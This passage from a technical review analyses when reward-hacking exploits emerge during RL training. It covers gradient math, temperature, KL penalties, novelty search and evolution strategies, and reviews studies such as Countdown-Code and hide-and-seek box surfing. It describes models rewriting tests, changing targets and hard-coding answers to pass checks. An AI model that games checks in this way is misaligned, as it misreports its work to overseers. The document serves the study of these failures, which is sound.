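Some verifier errors have almost no effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by whether the wrongly scored answer gains probability. They study a softmax policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The logit of an answer $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)A(y)\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(y),$$

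where the vector $\phi(y)$ describes the answer's features. The first term is the answer's own contribution, and the second is the influence of answers with similar features.

An error is usually harmless if the wrong answer still earns less than the policy's average reward, because that answer's own contribution is then negative. For example, a verifier that gives 0.3 to a worthless answer does little damage if the average is 0.5. The exception is a bad answer that closely resembles good ones, since the second term can raise its probability. Wang and colleagues explain the early onset of some planted biases in a similar way.

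Shang and colleagues also call errors on very improbable answers benign, but their proof covers only a limited time. Let $\pi_0$ be the total starting probability of the wrongly scored answers, $\Delta$ the largest error and $B$ the greatest length of a feature vector. Training with the errors stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of training without them up to time $T$ if

$$\pi_0 \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

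With $B = \Delta = 1$ and a tolerance of 1%, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million is provably harmless until about $T = 1$. Under the plain-gradient law derived earlier, an exploit with that probability and a reward advantage of 1 takes over at about $T = 500{,}000$. The guarantee is therefore extremely conservative, but it is consistent with the eventual takeover. Whether a rare error is benign depends on the length of the run.

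The errors that do attract probability include moderate rewards for common answers. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a more common mediocre answer earned 0.8 and everything else earned −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the mediocre answer also earned −1, the policy went straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues therefore call undervaluing a mediocre answer a beneficial error. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. In their proof, the time grows as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ with the mediocre reward and at most as $\pi_0^{-1}$ without it, where $\pi_0$ here is the best answer's starting probability. At a starting probability of one in a million, these powers differ by a factor of about three, ignoring constants.

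The theorem depends only on rewards and starting probabilities, so it also applies if the rare answer with the highest reward is an exploit. Partial credit for common honest attempts could then delay the exploit. Shang and colleagues didn't test this, but they trained a small language model to satisfy two writing constraints, with half a point for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, whereas it learned both when only full success was rewarded. But in some cases with one much easier constraint, the model learned both quickly with half points, and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

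### Planted keywords

In experiments from May 2026, Prime Intellect varied the starting probability and the competing task separately. It trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps with batches of 128 and secretly rewarded a chosen word. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table shows how many steps the word took to appear in half of the stories, next to the number predicted by each of the two scaling laws from the analysis of plateaus. Both predictions use the full formulas for the takeover time, scaled to match the result for "midnight".

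| Word | Share of stories before training | Observed steps to 50% | Predicted by the $\log(1/p)$ law | Predicted by the $1/p$ law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 | 165 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 83 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither law fits the whole range. The logarithmic law matches "forgotten" but predicts far too fast a rise for the three rarest words. The $1/p$ law predicts too slow a rise for "copper", "ocean" and "Tuesday", the last of which was in nearly half of the stories at step 100. The law for GRPO with very large groups lies between the two and predicts 41 steps for "copper" and 33 for "ocean", but only 58 for "Tuesday".

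Prime Intellect's description of the curve also doesn't match the numbers. The company calls the relationship log-linear above a baseline of about 1%, with each doubling of the baseline saving three to five steps, and says the curve flattens below 1%. The description is roughly right above 1%, where going from "midnight" to "forgotten" saves three steps per doubling. Below 1%, however, the curve gets steeper. Going from "ocean" to "midnight" saves about 15 steps per doubling, and the single doubling from "Tuesday" to "copper" saves more than 55. The curve looks flat only between "copper" and "ocean", which have nearly equal times. The company's explanation, that an early search phase takes up most of the time for rare words, would also make the curve steeper.

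Some of the irregularity may come from the baselines. All six are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A word that appears once in 640 stories could have a true rate anywhere from about one in 25,000 to one in 115, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. The words also differ in how easily they fit a story. Rewarding "copper" hardly affected other words, because a forest story can easily include a copper key. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the stories themselves, and "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12. That larger change could have slowed the spread of "Tuesday" regardless of its rarity.

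Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor, meaning that rarity delays an exploit but never prevents it. With exact gradients and unlimited training, this is true of any exploit that has a probability above zero and earns more than the alternatives. The company's experiments are much weaker evidence for real runs, because none of its words was rare enough to test a floor and it reports no repeated runs with different seeds. A run of 100 steps with 128 stories each produces 12,800 stories, so a word with a baseline rate of 0.16% should turn up about 20 times even without reinforcement. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 would have a 12% chance of turning up at all. No exploit took hold in Lyu and colleagues' unmodified model, which shows that a floor can exist in practice for a run of fixed length.

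In another set of runs, the rewarded word was "silver" and the visible task was instead to write short texts under constraints such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The total reward was a weighted average of the score for meeting the constraints and a hidden score for using the word.

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
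| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the one easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. A task that was too easy gave little protection, because every answer got full marks and only the hidden word distinguished them. An extra rule banning the letter "v" encouraged the exploit, even though "silver" itself broke that rule. Prime Intellect's explanation is that so many other words contain a "v" that the visible score soon stopped improving.

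GRPO's normalisation can produce this kind of competition. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 contains the word. If the visible scores are all equal, that answer has an advantage of 3.9, whatever weight the hidden score has. If the hidden score has a weight of 0.2 and the visible scores vary independently of the word with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word's average advantage drops to about 1.1, because the visible scores account for most of the spread in the group. If training subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, this reduction disappears, and the competition must come from noise or shared parameters.

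With one run per setting, the gap between 51 and 58 steps could be chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is harder to explain that way. Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of takeover. This peak gives little early warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is always greatest when half the answers earn it.

### Where the starting probability comes from

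A model's propensity for an exploit comes from its pretraining, its fine-tuning and the prompt. Even a prompt meant to discourage an exploit can make it take over sooner. When Prime Intellect told the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took over at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. With a 3B model, it took over at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The company suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even when the prompt says to avoid them. Measuring the word's frequency under each prompt before training would test this, but the report doesn't give those frequencies.

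Fine-tuning data can have a much larger effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, its solution and the test, and can edit both, so it can cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and only two learned to exploit the task. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only examples that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or just under 190, were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find a solution. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning they began to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B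 peaked at rates between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of cases when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85% when it sampled normally. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated this model's training without the cheating examples, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

The cheating examples were thus decisive for Qwen2.5-7B, but their effect varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, and the rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The concentration of cheats also mattered. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Hacking began earlier at 10% and 20% than at 5%. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share. The 10% set contained 200 cheats, and in the first experiment the model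 had seen nearly as many, mixed with more than 15,000 honest examples, and stayed below 20%.

Fine-tuning may also determine which exploit a model finds. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. The models also differ in size, which could explain the difference.

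An exploit spreads faster if a model that learns it on one problem also tries it on others. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained were slow to hack because they tend not to generalise this way across coding problems. Qwen3-8B's high rate of cheating in Countdown-Code is compatible with that explanation, because the same edit to the test file works on every puzzle. Some generalisation occurs even between tasks. After training on Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems it had not trained on, up from 4% before training. These solutions mostly hard-coded the expected answers. A training run can therefore raise the starting probability of exploits that its verifier never rewarded.

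## How exploration methods change which exploits are reached

So far, the policy has sampled answers from its own probabilities and learned only from their reward. Exploration methods change how it samples, what it learns from, or both. They can make rare answers more common, keep behaviour that currently scores worse, or reward intermediate steps so that reaching the exploit no longer requires passing through lower reward. Most training recipes also contain rules that limit exploration. The two-step exploit is a convenient test for all of these methods and rules. An honest answer earns 0.6, and at first the model starts the exploit in 10% of rollouts and finishes a tenth of those attempts. Without an exploration method, training cuts the chance of starting to 0.09%, and the exploit takes over only at a time of about 6,700.

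### Sampling temperature

The *temperature* $T$ divides a model's logits before the softmax, so each token's probability becomes proportional to $\pi(\text{token})^{1/T}$. Temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more common, but they also make slips more common, which matters if the model has to write the exploit out correctly. Suppose an exploit needs one unusual token with a probability of 0.1%, followed by 50 routine tokens that the model gets right 99% of the time each. If every token is a choice between one right and one wrong option, temperature has these effects:

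| Temperature | Chance of the unusual token | Chance of getting the next 50 right | Complete exploits per million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001% | 98% | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10% | 61% | 605 |
| 1.2 | 0.32% | 34% | 1,077 |
| 1.5 | 0.99% | 10% | 1,010 |
| 2.0 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 255 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.6 makes this exploit 60 times rarer, while raising it never doubles the rate. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for reward in general, where both too much and too little randomness make high-advantage rollouts less likely.

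A sampling temperature of 1.5 raises the chances of starting and of finishing the two-step exploit from 10% to 19% each, so complete exploits become 3.5 times as common. This makes the first complete exploit likely to come sooner, but starting the exploit still earns less on average than answering honestly.

The most direct experiment is in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026). They trained a model to write strategies for simulated regulations whose loopholes legislators or courts had later closed, and counted how many of the known loopholes it rediscovered. In three of the environments, they varied the temperature. The model found 57% of the loopholes at 0.3, 70% at the default of 1.0, and 80% at 1.5. Each environment appears to have ten known loopholes, so the counts would be 17, 21 and 24 out of 30, and a difference of three or four could easily be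 chance. The increase fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure when any of the loopholes became common.

Honest solutions also depend on exploration, so lowering the temperature to avoid exploits can also make them harder to find. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that early training was unstable at a temperature of 0.6 and more stable at 1.2.

### Entropy bonuses and the starting-policy penalty

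Two other common settings change the objective itself. An *entropy bonus* pays the policy for keeping its choices spread out. A *starting-policy penalty* charges it for moving away from the policy it started with, $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With both, training maximises

$$E[r] + \tau H(\pi) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

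where $H$ is the entropy and $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each term.

In the two-step exploit, an entropy bonus on the decision to start changes the rate at which its log-odds move to

$$2p(1-p)\left[q - 0.6 + \tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right].$$

The last term grows as $p$ shrinks, so it pushes back harder the more training suppresses the exploit. The penalty pushes back too, because it resists any move away from the initial 10%. Numerical integration gives the following results, with the penalty applied to both decisions:

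| Setting | Lowest chance of starting | Time until the model starts it in half of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09% | 6,700 |
| Entropy bonus, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.17% | 3,300 |
| Starting-policy penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.35% | 1,800 |
| Entropy bonus, $\tau = 0.1$ | 3.3% | 200 |

A penalty that developers usually consider a safeguard therefore speeds up this exploit almost fourfold. The penalty keeps the model making attempts while they bring no benefit, and the model learns from those attempts how to complete the exploit. For a one-step exploit with the same initial success rate and benefit, the same penalty instead delays takeover from about 135 to 160.

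The penalty can also stop an exploit permanently rather than only delay it. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so an exploit that earns $D$ more than the honest answer can increase its odds by a factor of at most $e^{D/\beta}$. With $D = 0.4$, an exploit that starts at 1% can reach a probability of one half only if $\beta$ is below about 0.087. For an exploit that starts at one in a million, $\beta$ has to be below 0.029. This threshold is only three times lower for an exploit 10,000 times rarer, so a weak penalty allows even extremely rare exploits to become common, given enough training.

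Changing the penalty weight made little difference in two experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. Liu, Mou and colleagues tried weights up to 0.5, and their training runs found between 67% and 73% of the loopholes, compared with 70% without a penalty. Entropy bonuses also made no consistent difference.

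But in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a penalty weight of only 0.005 prevented a collapse. The model's reward depended on its own output probabilities, without any check of its answers. Without the penalty, the model drifted into almost perfectly predictable outputs of about 8,180 tokens, compared with around 1,170 tokens when the penalty was used. The studies probably disagree because some exploits require a larger change in the model's output than others. One unusual choice with a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 7 to an answer's log-probability penalty, while thousands of odd tokens can add hundreds. The studies also use different reward scales, so their weights aren't directly comparable.

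Entropy is hard to control in practice. *Magistral* found that with the same entropy bonus coefficient, entropy fell when the training data were all mathematics and rose excessively when they included code. It also found that a KL penalty mostly hindered training, and it favored adjusting the clipping limit instead.

*Clipping* removes the incentive to raise a rewarded token's probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its value when the policy sampled it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, one round of updates can take a common token from 50% to 60%, but a rare one only from 0.1% to 0.12%. At that pace, going from 0.1% to 50% takes at least 35 rounds, and the token has to appear in each. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.3 reduces this minimum to 24. Probabilities can still exceed the limit, and clipping has no effect if training makes only one update per batch. Clipping would slow both the suppression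 of the two-step exploit and its later growth, so it has no clear overall effect on which exploit becomes dominant.

Low entropy doesn't reliably protect against hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained three versions of a model on fixed preference data with different penalty strengths, then trained each against a learned reward. Versions trained with stronger penalties had lower entropy and later hacked the reward faster. The paper suggests this happens because low-entropy policies write answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where it makes more errors. It also offers a proof that a stronger penalty lowers entropy, but the proof relies on a property that implies the reverse, so only the measurements support the link. If this link holds, a training setting can make an exploit of a given verifier rarer while leading the policy towards answers that the verifier scores inaccurately.

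*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that the reward model is more accurate in flat regions of the objective. It uses gradient regularization to steer updates towards those regions, and reports better results than with a KL penalty.

No published experiment appears to vary temperature, entropy or the starting-policy penalty while measuring the onset of a known exploit, so the predictions in the table above are untested. Deng and colleagues varied model size, prompt order, learning rate and the number of rollouts across 325 runs, but not temperature, entropy or the penalty. The most informative test would use one exploit that takes a single choice and one that takes two choices, because the starting-policy penalty should delay the first and speed up the second.

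### Rewards for novelty

A novelty bonus pays the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations, whether or not they lead to reward. In *random network distillation*, a fixed network with random weights, $f$, converts each situation $s$ into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to predict these numbers from the situations the agent has visited. The bonus is the prediction error,

$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s)\rVert^2,$$

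which is large for unfamiliar situations and shrinks as they become familiar.

Attempts at the two-step exploit initially earn an average reward of 0.1, while honest answers earn 0.6, so a bonus for each attempt must start above 0.5 to make attempting worthwhile. The bonus can shrink as the model gets better at finishing the exploit, but it has to last until the completion rate reaches 0.6. If the model keeps starting the exploit 10% of the time, that takes about 75 time units, compared with thousands without a bonus. If the bonus fades sooner, training still suppresses the exploit, only later. Bonuses are harder to design for language because almost every long answer is new word for word, so a bonus based on the raw text would mostly reward trivial differences.

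*Novelty search* does not use the objective. It compares each candidate's behaviour with that of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023, *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*). It then selects candidates with high novelty scores, commonly measured as the average distance to the $k$ nearest behaviours. A failed attempt at an exploit can therefore survive just because it behaves unlike anything in the archive.

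*Quality-diversity* methods use the objective, but only to compare similar candidates. MAP-Elites, for example, divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. A botched exploit that scores 0 and an honest program that scores 0.6 don't compete if they fall into different cells, so the botched exploit can stay in the archive, where one edit can complete it. Both methods therefore let a search reach an exploit however low the intermediate candidates score.

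The exploits that novelty search reaches depend on how the designer describes behaviour. If the only descriptor is whether the program passed its tests, a failed attempt at an exploit looks the same as any other failure, and the search discards it. Gašperov and Đurasević also suspect that novelty search can get stuck because it may select a candidate that differs a lot from its neighbours, even when those neighbours all behave alike and lead to no new behaviour.

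Liu, Mou and colleagues put a similar pressure on the model in their environments. After each training iteration, they turn every loophole the model has exploited into a written rule and add it to the prompt. A strategy that breaks one of these rules earns nothing, so the list works much like a novelty archive. When they extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, the best scores mostly came early, but the number of distinct loopholes kept growing and ended between 12 and 65.

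This pressure didn't help every search. Across the 32 historical environments, reinforcement learning found 61% of the known loopholes, and plain sampling found 54% in one pass. Repeatedly prompting the same model with the growing list, without changing its weights, found 43%. In 20 fictional environments with planted loopholes, plain sampling did best, finding 61% compared with 52% for reinforcement learning. A single planted loophole may be easy enough to find without exploration.

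### Saved states and paid steps

*Go-Explore*, a method developed for video games with rare rewards, keeps an archive of situations it has reached and a route back to each, so it doesn't have to rediscover the early steps. At every iteration it picks a situation from the archive, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new situations it finds. It also replaces an old route when it finds a better one. After it finds a good solution, a separate stage trains a policy to reproduce it.

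Returning to saved states matters more for longer exploits. If an exploit takes five steps, each with a 10% chance of success, an ordinary policy needs 100,000 rollouts on average to complete it once. A search that saves its progress after each step needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. This assumes that the search identifies which intermediate states to save and keeps returning to the latest one, which is optimistic if the archive contains many dead ends.

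Returning to a saved state is easy with a language model, because a partial answer is text that the model can continue. If training on the two-step exploit begins from a saved answer in which the model has already started the exploit, the model practises finishing it in every rollout. The completion rate then rises from 10% to 60% in about 7.5 time units. This doesn't train the decision to start the exploit, because the model doesn't make that decision in those rollouts.

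Another way to remove a valley is to reward the steps inside it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes the standard safe form, *potential-based shaping*, which adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from situation $s$ to $s'$. The function $\phi$ scores how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Any choice of $\phi$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so shaping can speed up discovery without changing what there is to discover.

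Shaping would not help GRPO reach the two-step exploit, though. Without discounting, the bonus for starting and the deduction at the end cancel, and a failed attempt still earns 0 in total. GRPO uses only that total, so shaping helps only with algorithms that assign credit to individual steps.

Ordinary partial credit doesn't cancel out. If a botched exploit earned 0.3, starting the exploit would raise expected reward once the completion rate passed 43%, compared with 60% before. The coding environment of Deng and colleagues does something similar by accident, because a botched exploit that compiles earns as much as an honest failure. On problems the model can't solve, botching the exploit therefore loses no reward, so expected reward is flat where there would otherwise be a valley.

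Penalties for failed exploits deepen the valley. If a failed exploit lost the model 1 point, it would need a completion rate of 80% before attempting the exploit raised its expected reward. Liu, Mou and colleagues tested something similar by multiplying their simulator's deductions for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. This fits the valley-depth theory, but their training ranks strategies within each group, so a larger deduction matters only when it changes the ranking.

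### Perturbing parameters with evolution strategies

The methods above vary what a model does from moment to moment. An evolution strategy, the method that Dailey and colleagues used, varies the model itself. If copy $n$ has random noise $\varepsilon_n$ added to the parameters $\theta$ and earns a reward of $R_n$, the update from $N$ copies, with a learning rate of $\alpha$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\varepsilon_n.$$

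Each copy can then act deterministically, always choosing its most likely option. In the two-step exploit, let $a$ be the share of copies that start it and $b$ the share that would finish. If the noise affects the two decisions independently, the average reward is $0.6(1-a) + ab$, which has the same form as before, so there is the same pressure to stop starting the exploit. But if the same noise pushes both decisions in the same direction, the copies that start are also the ones that finish, and the average reward is $0.6 + 0.4a$, which rises steadily with $a$. Tying the two decisions together therefore removes the valley when the copies are deterministic, although it created a true valley for a policy that samples its actions.

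The best-known exploit found by an evolution strategy comes from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which trained networks with 1.7 million parameters on eight Atari games. Its canonical evolution strategy makes 798 copies of the network per iteration and moves towards a weighted average of the best 50. The best copy gets about 8% of the weight, so one lucky copy can strongly influence the update.

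In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one agent finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The game didn't advance, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why the bug occurred. After the longer of their two training times, one of three runs averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. At the earlier checkpoint, no run had averaged more than 8,000.

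The trained network triggered the bug unreliably and got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games with different starting conditions. An exploit can therefore dominate the average score while failing most of the time, if its score is high enough when it works.

Another Q*bert agent learned to jump off a platform when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated the cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let each episode continue after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies spanning several lives. If episodes had ended at the first death, the agent could not have benefited from the cycle. In other games, their runs settled on poor strategies, such as diving to the seabed in Seaquest and running out of oxygen. They call these local optima, but their evidence is that scores stopped rising,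 which a plateau would also explain.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to tune language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 copies per iteration. They reported less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning, but tested this on one task and one model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers and rewarded brevity alone, not correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was no KL penalty or its weight was 0.01, but not when the weight was about 0.017 or 0.046. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, although it had no KL penalty.

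The comparison reports four runs per setting and two settings of the evolution strategy. Hacking occurred in none of those eight runs, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 31%. Random token sampling can also easily find this exploit by chance, so the comparison may favour a method whose copies don't sample tokens.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that sampling at every token gives reinforcement learning many chances to hit a single hacking action. The second is that an evolution strategy maximises the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of models, so an exploit that works only at very particular parameter values scores poorly. They say their broader account still lacks direct evidence. Averaging over a neighbourhood would not protect against an empty `run_tests()`, because many slightly different models could write one equally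 well. Parameter noise makes the tied version of the two-step exploit easier to find.

Later work weakens the comparison further. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies and GRPO were within three or four percentage points of each other in accuracy, not the large lead Qiu and colleagues reported. It suggests that differences in GRPO implementations or settings may explain the discrepancy. Such differences could also affect hacking. Qiu and colleagues' models stayed close to the original model on the brevity task, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that evolution strategies move the weights much farther than GRPO and change behaviour more broadly on other tasks.

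Evolution strategies can also stall on a plateau. Cho and Han point out in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that copies often tie when the reward is either right or wrong, and a tie gives the update no direction. A rare exploit can break a tie only if it becomes some copy's most likely choice. Suppose the honest option is 99 times as likely as the exploit. If the noise typically shifts the log-odds by 1, about two copies in a million will choose the exploit, and if it shifts them by 2, about one in 90 will. Ordinary sampling would produce the exploit in one rollout in 100.

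Searching over prompts takes even larger steps, because one edit to an instruction can specify both halves of a two-step exploit, and the model can skip the period of failed attempts. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and used an optimiser to rewrite its instructions in environments with exploitable rewards. The optimised instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those descriptions improved the model's behaviour while preserving its legitimate gains.

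## Recorded cases of exploits found late, early or never

An exploit can appear late because it is rare, because the policy is on a reward plateau, or because the policy must cross a valley of lower reward to reach it. Each cause should leave a different pattern in the training logs.

| Cause of the delay | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Rarity | Almost no rewarded exploits for most of the wait, and very different dates in repeated runs |
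| Plateau | Some rewarded exploits from early on, with a share that grows slowly and then quickly |
| Valley | Attempts that become rarer before they become common, because failed ones earn less than honest answers |

Wu and Tang's LeetCode runs come closest to the valley pattern, because attempts to rewrite the tests declined and then returned. Most other records give only a date or a final exploit rate, so we have to infer the cause from how the environment assigns reward.

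### Abrupt shifts in larger models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt designed nine faulty proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of pandemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes. They trained policies of many sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

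| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Does the true reward drop? | Is the shift abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
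| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Ignores the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest abrupt shift involves a car that has to merge onto a highway. Small networks merge the car, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop it on the ramp so that the more numerous highway cars never have to brake. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average commute time because the car on the ramp is stuck.

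These shifts occur as model size increases, not as training goes on. They show which networks ended up with an exploit, but not when any network found it or why the small ones missed it. Stopping a car takes very little computation, so a small network could probably represent the exploit but might not be able to reach it through training. A car that hesitates while merging may hold up traffic more than one that merges cleanly or one that stops, in which case the proxy reward would fall before it rose as the policy moved from merging to stopping. To test this, one could train a small network to copy the large one and then continue training it on the proxy. If it kept stopping the car, that would indicate that the small networks could represent the exploit but failed to reach it.

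A gradual gain in ability can produce an abrupt shift even if training works the same way at every size. In the two-step exploit analysed earlier, changing only how often the model initially finishes what it starts has a large effect:

| Initial completion rate | Lowest chance of starting | Time until the model starts it in half of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About one in 530,000 | Far longer than any realistic run |
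| 10% | 0.09% | 6,700 |
| 20% | 1.9% | 320 |
| 30% | 4.9% | 115 |

After 1,000 time units, a model that starts at 10% shows no sign of the exploit, while one that starts at 20% mostly uses the exploit. A plot of final exploit rates against ability would show a jump between them, and extrapolating from the smaller model would not predict it. Pan and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the shifts they found.

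As a check, they varied three other things, including how finely the car's acceleration was rounded in the traffic simulator and how much infection testing was done in the pandemic model. Finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward, so someone watching only the proxy would have missed the drop. More testing, which gives the policy better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

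In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky flying too little, proxy and true reward rose together early in training, but the true reward later fell while the proxy kept rising. This matches the reversals that Karwowski and colleagues found, which do not require a valley. The proxy appears to be the one the table lists as harmless, presumably because the table records the effect of model size. A proxy can therefore look safe at every model size tested and still fail with more training.

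Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 rollouts, before 1% of training was complete and again at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. Reward pairs with a very high correlation showed no hacking, and the one pair with a negative correlation was among those that showed the most. Hacking also occurred in several pairs with a lower but clearly positive correlation. An early correlation may therefore help to classify extreme cases but is of little use for the rest.

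### Box surfing after 380 million episodes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator containing boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment after a preparation phase, the hiders get 1 point if all are out of the seekers' sight and lose 1 if any is visible. The seekers get the opposite score. Neither team gets points directly for using objects.

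| New behaviour | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts | 380 million |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. The seekers instead learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

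The figure of 380 million episodes overstates how long the seekers took to find the exploit. Until the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers could simply use a ramp, so surfing offered little extra reward. Counted from that point, the exploit took closer to 270 million episodes to find. A forecast based on the seekers' rewards at the start of training would have given surfing almost no advantage, because the hiders had not yet changed which behaviours earned reward.

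The scoring suggests a plateau, where partial steps toward surfing earn nothing, more than a valley, where they lower the score. Once the hiders are sealed in a fort, the seekers lose a point at every timestep whatever they do, so wasting time with a box barely lowers their score. Surfing is also rare because it takes several steps in the right order. Counting brief, accidental rides in checkpoints from before 380 million episodes would help show whether surfing was delayed because such rides almost never happened or because training was slow to amplify rides that were already common.

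Baker and colleagues used batches of 64,000 short segments of play, and halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed to reach the ramp-locking stage. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached that stage in the episodes allotted. Rarity alone can't explain this, because the chance of a first success depends on the total number of episodes, not on how training divides them into batches. The smaller batches probably made the updates too noisy to build on early successes. Ramp locking is an ordinary counterstrategy, and the researchers don't report the same test for surfing.

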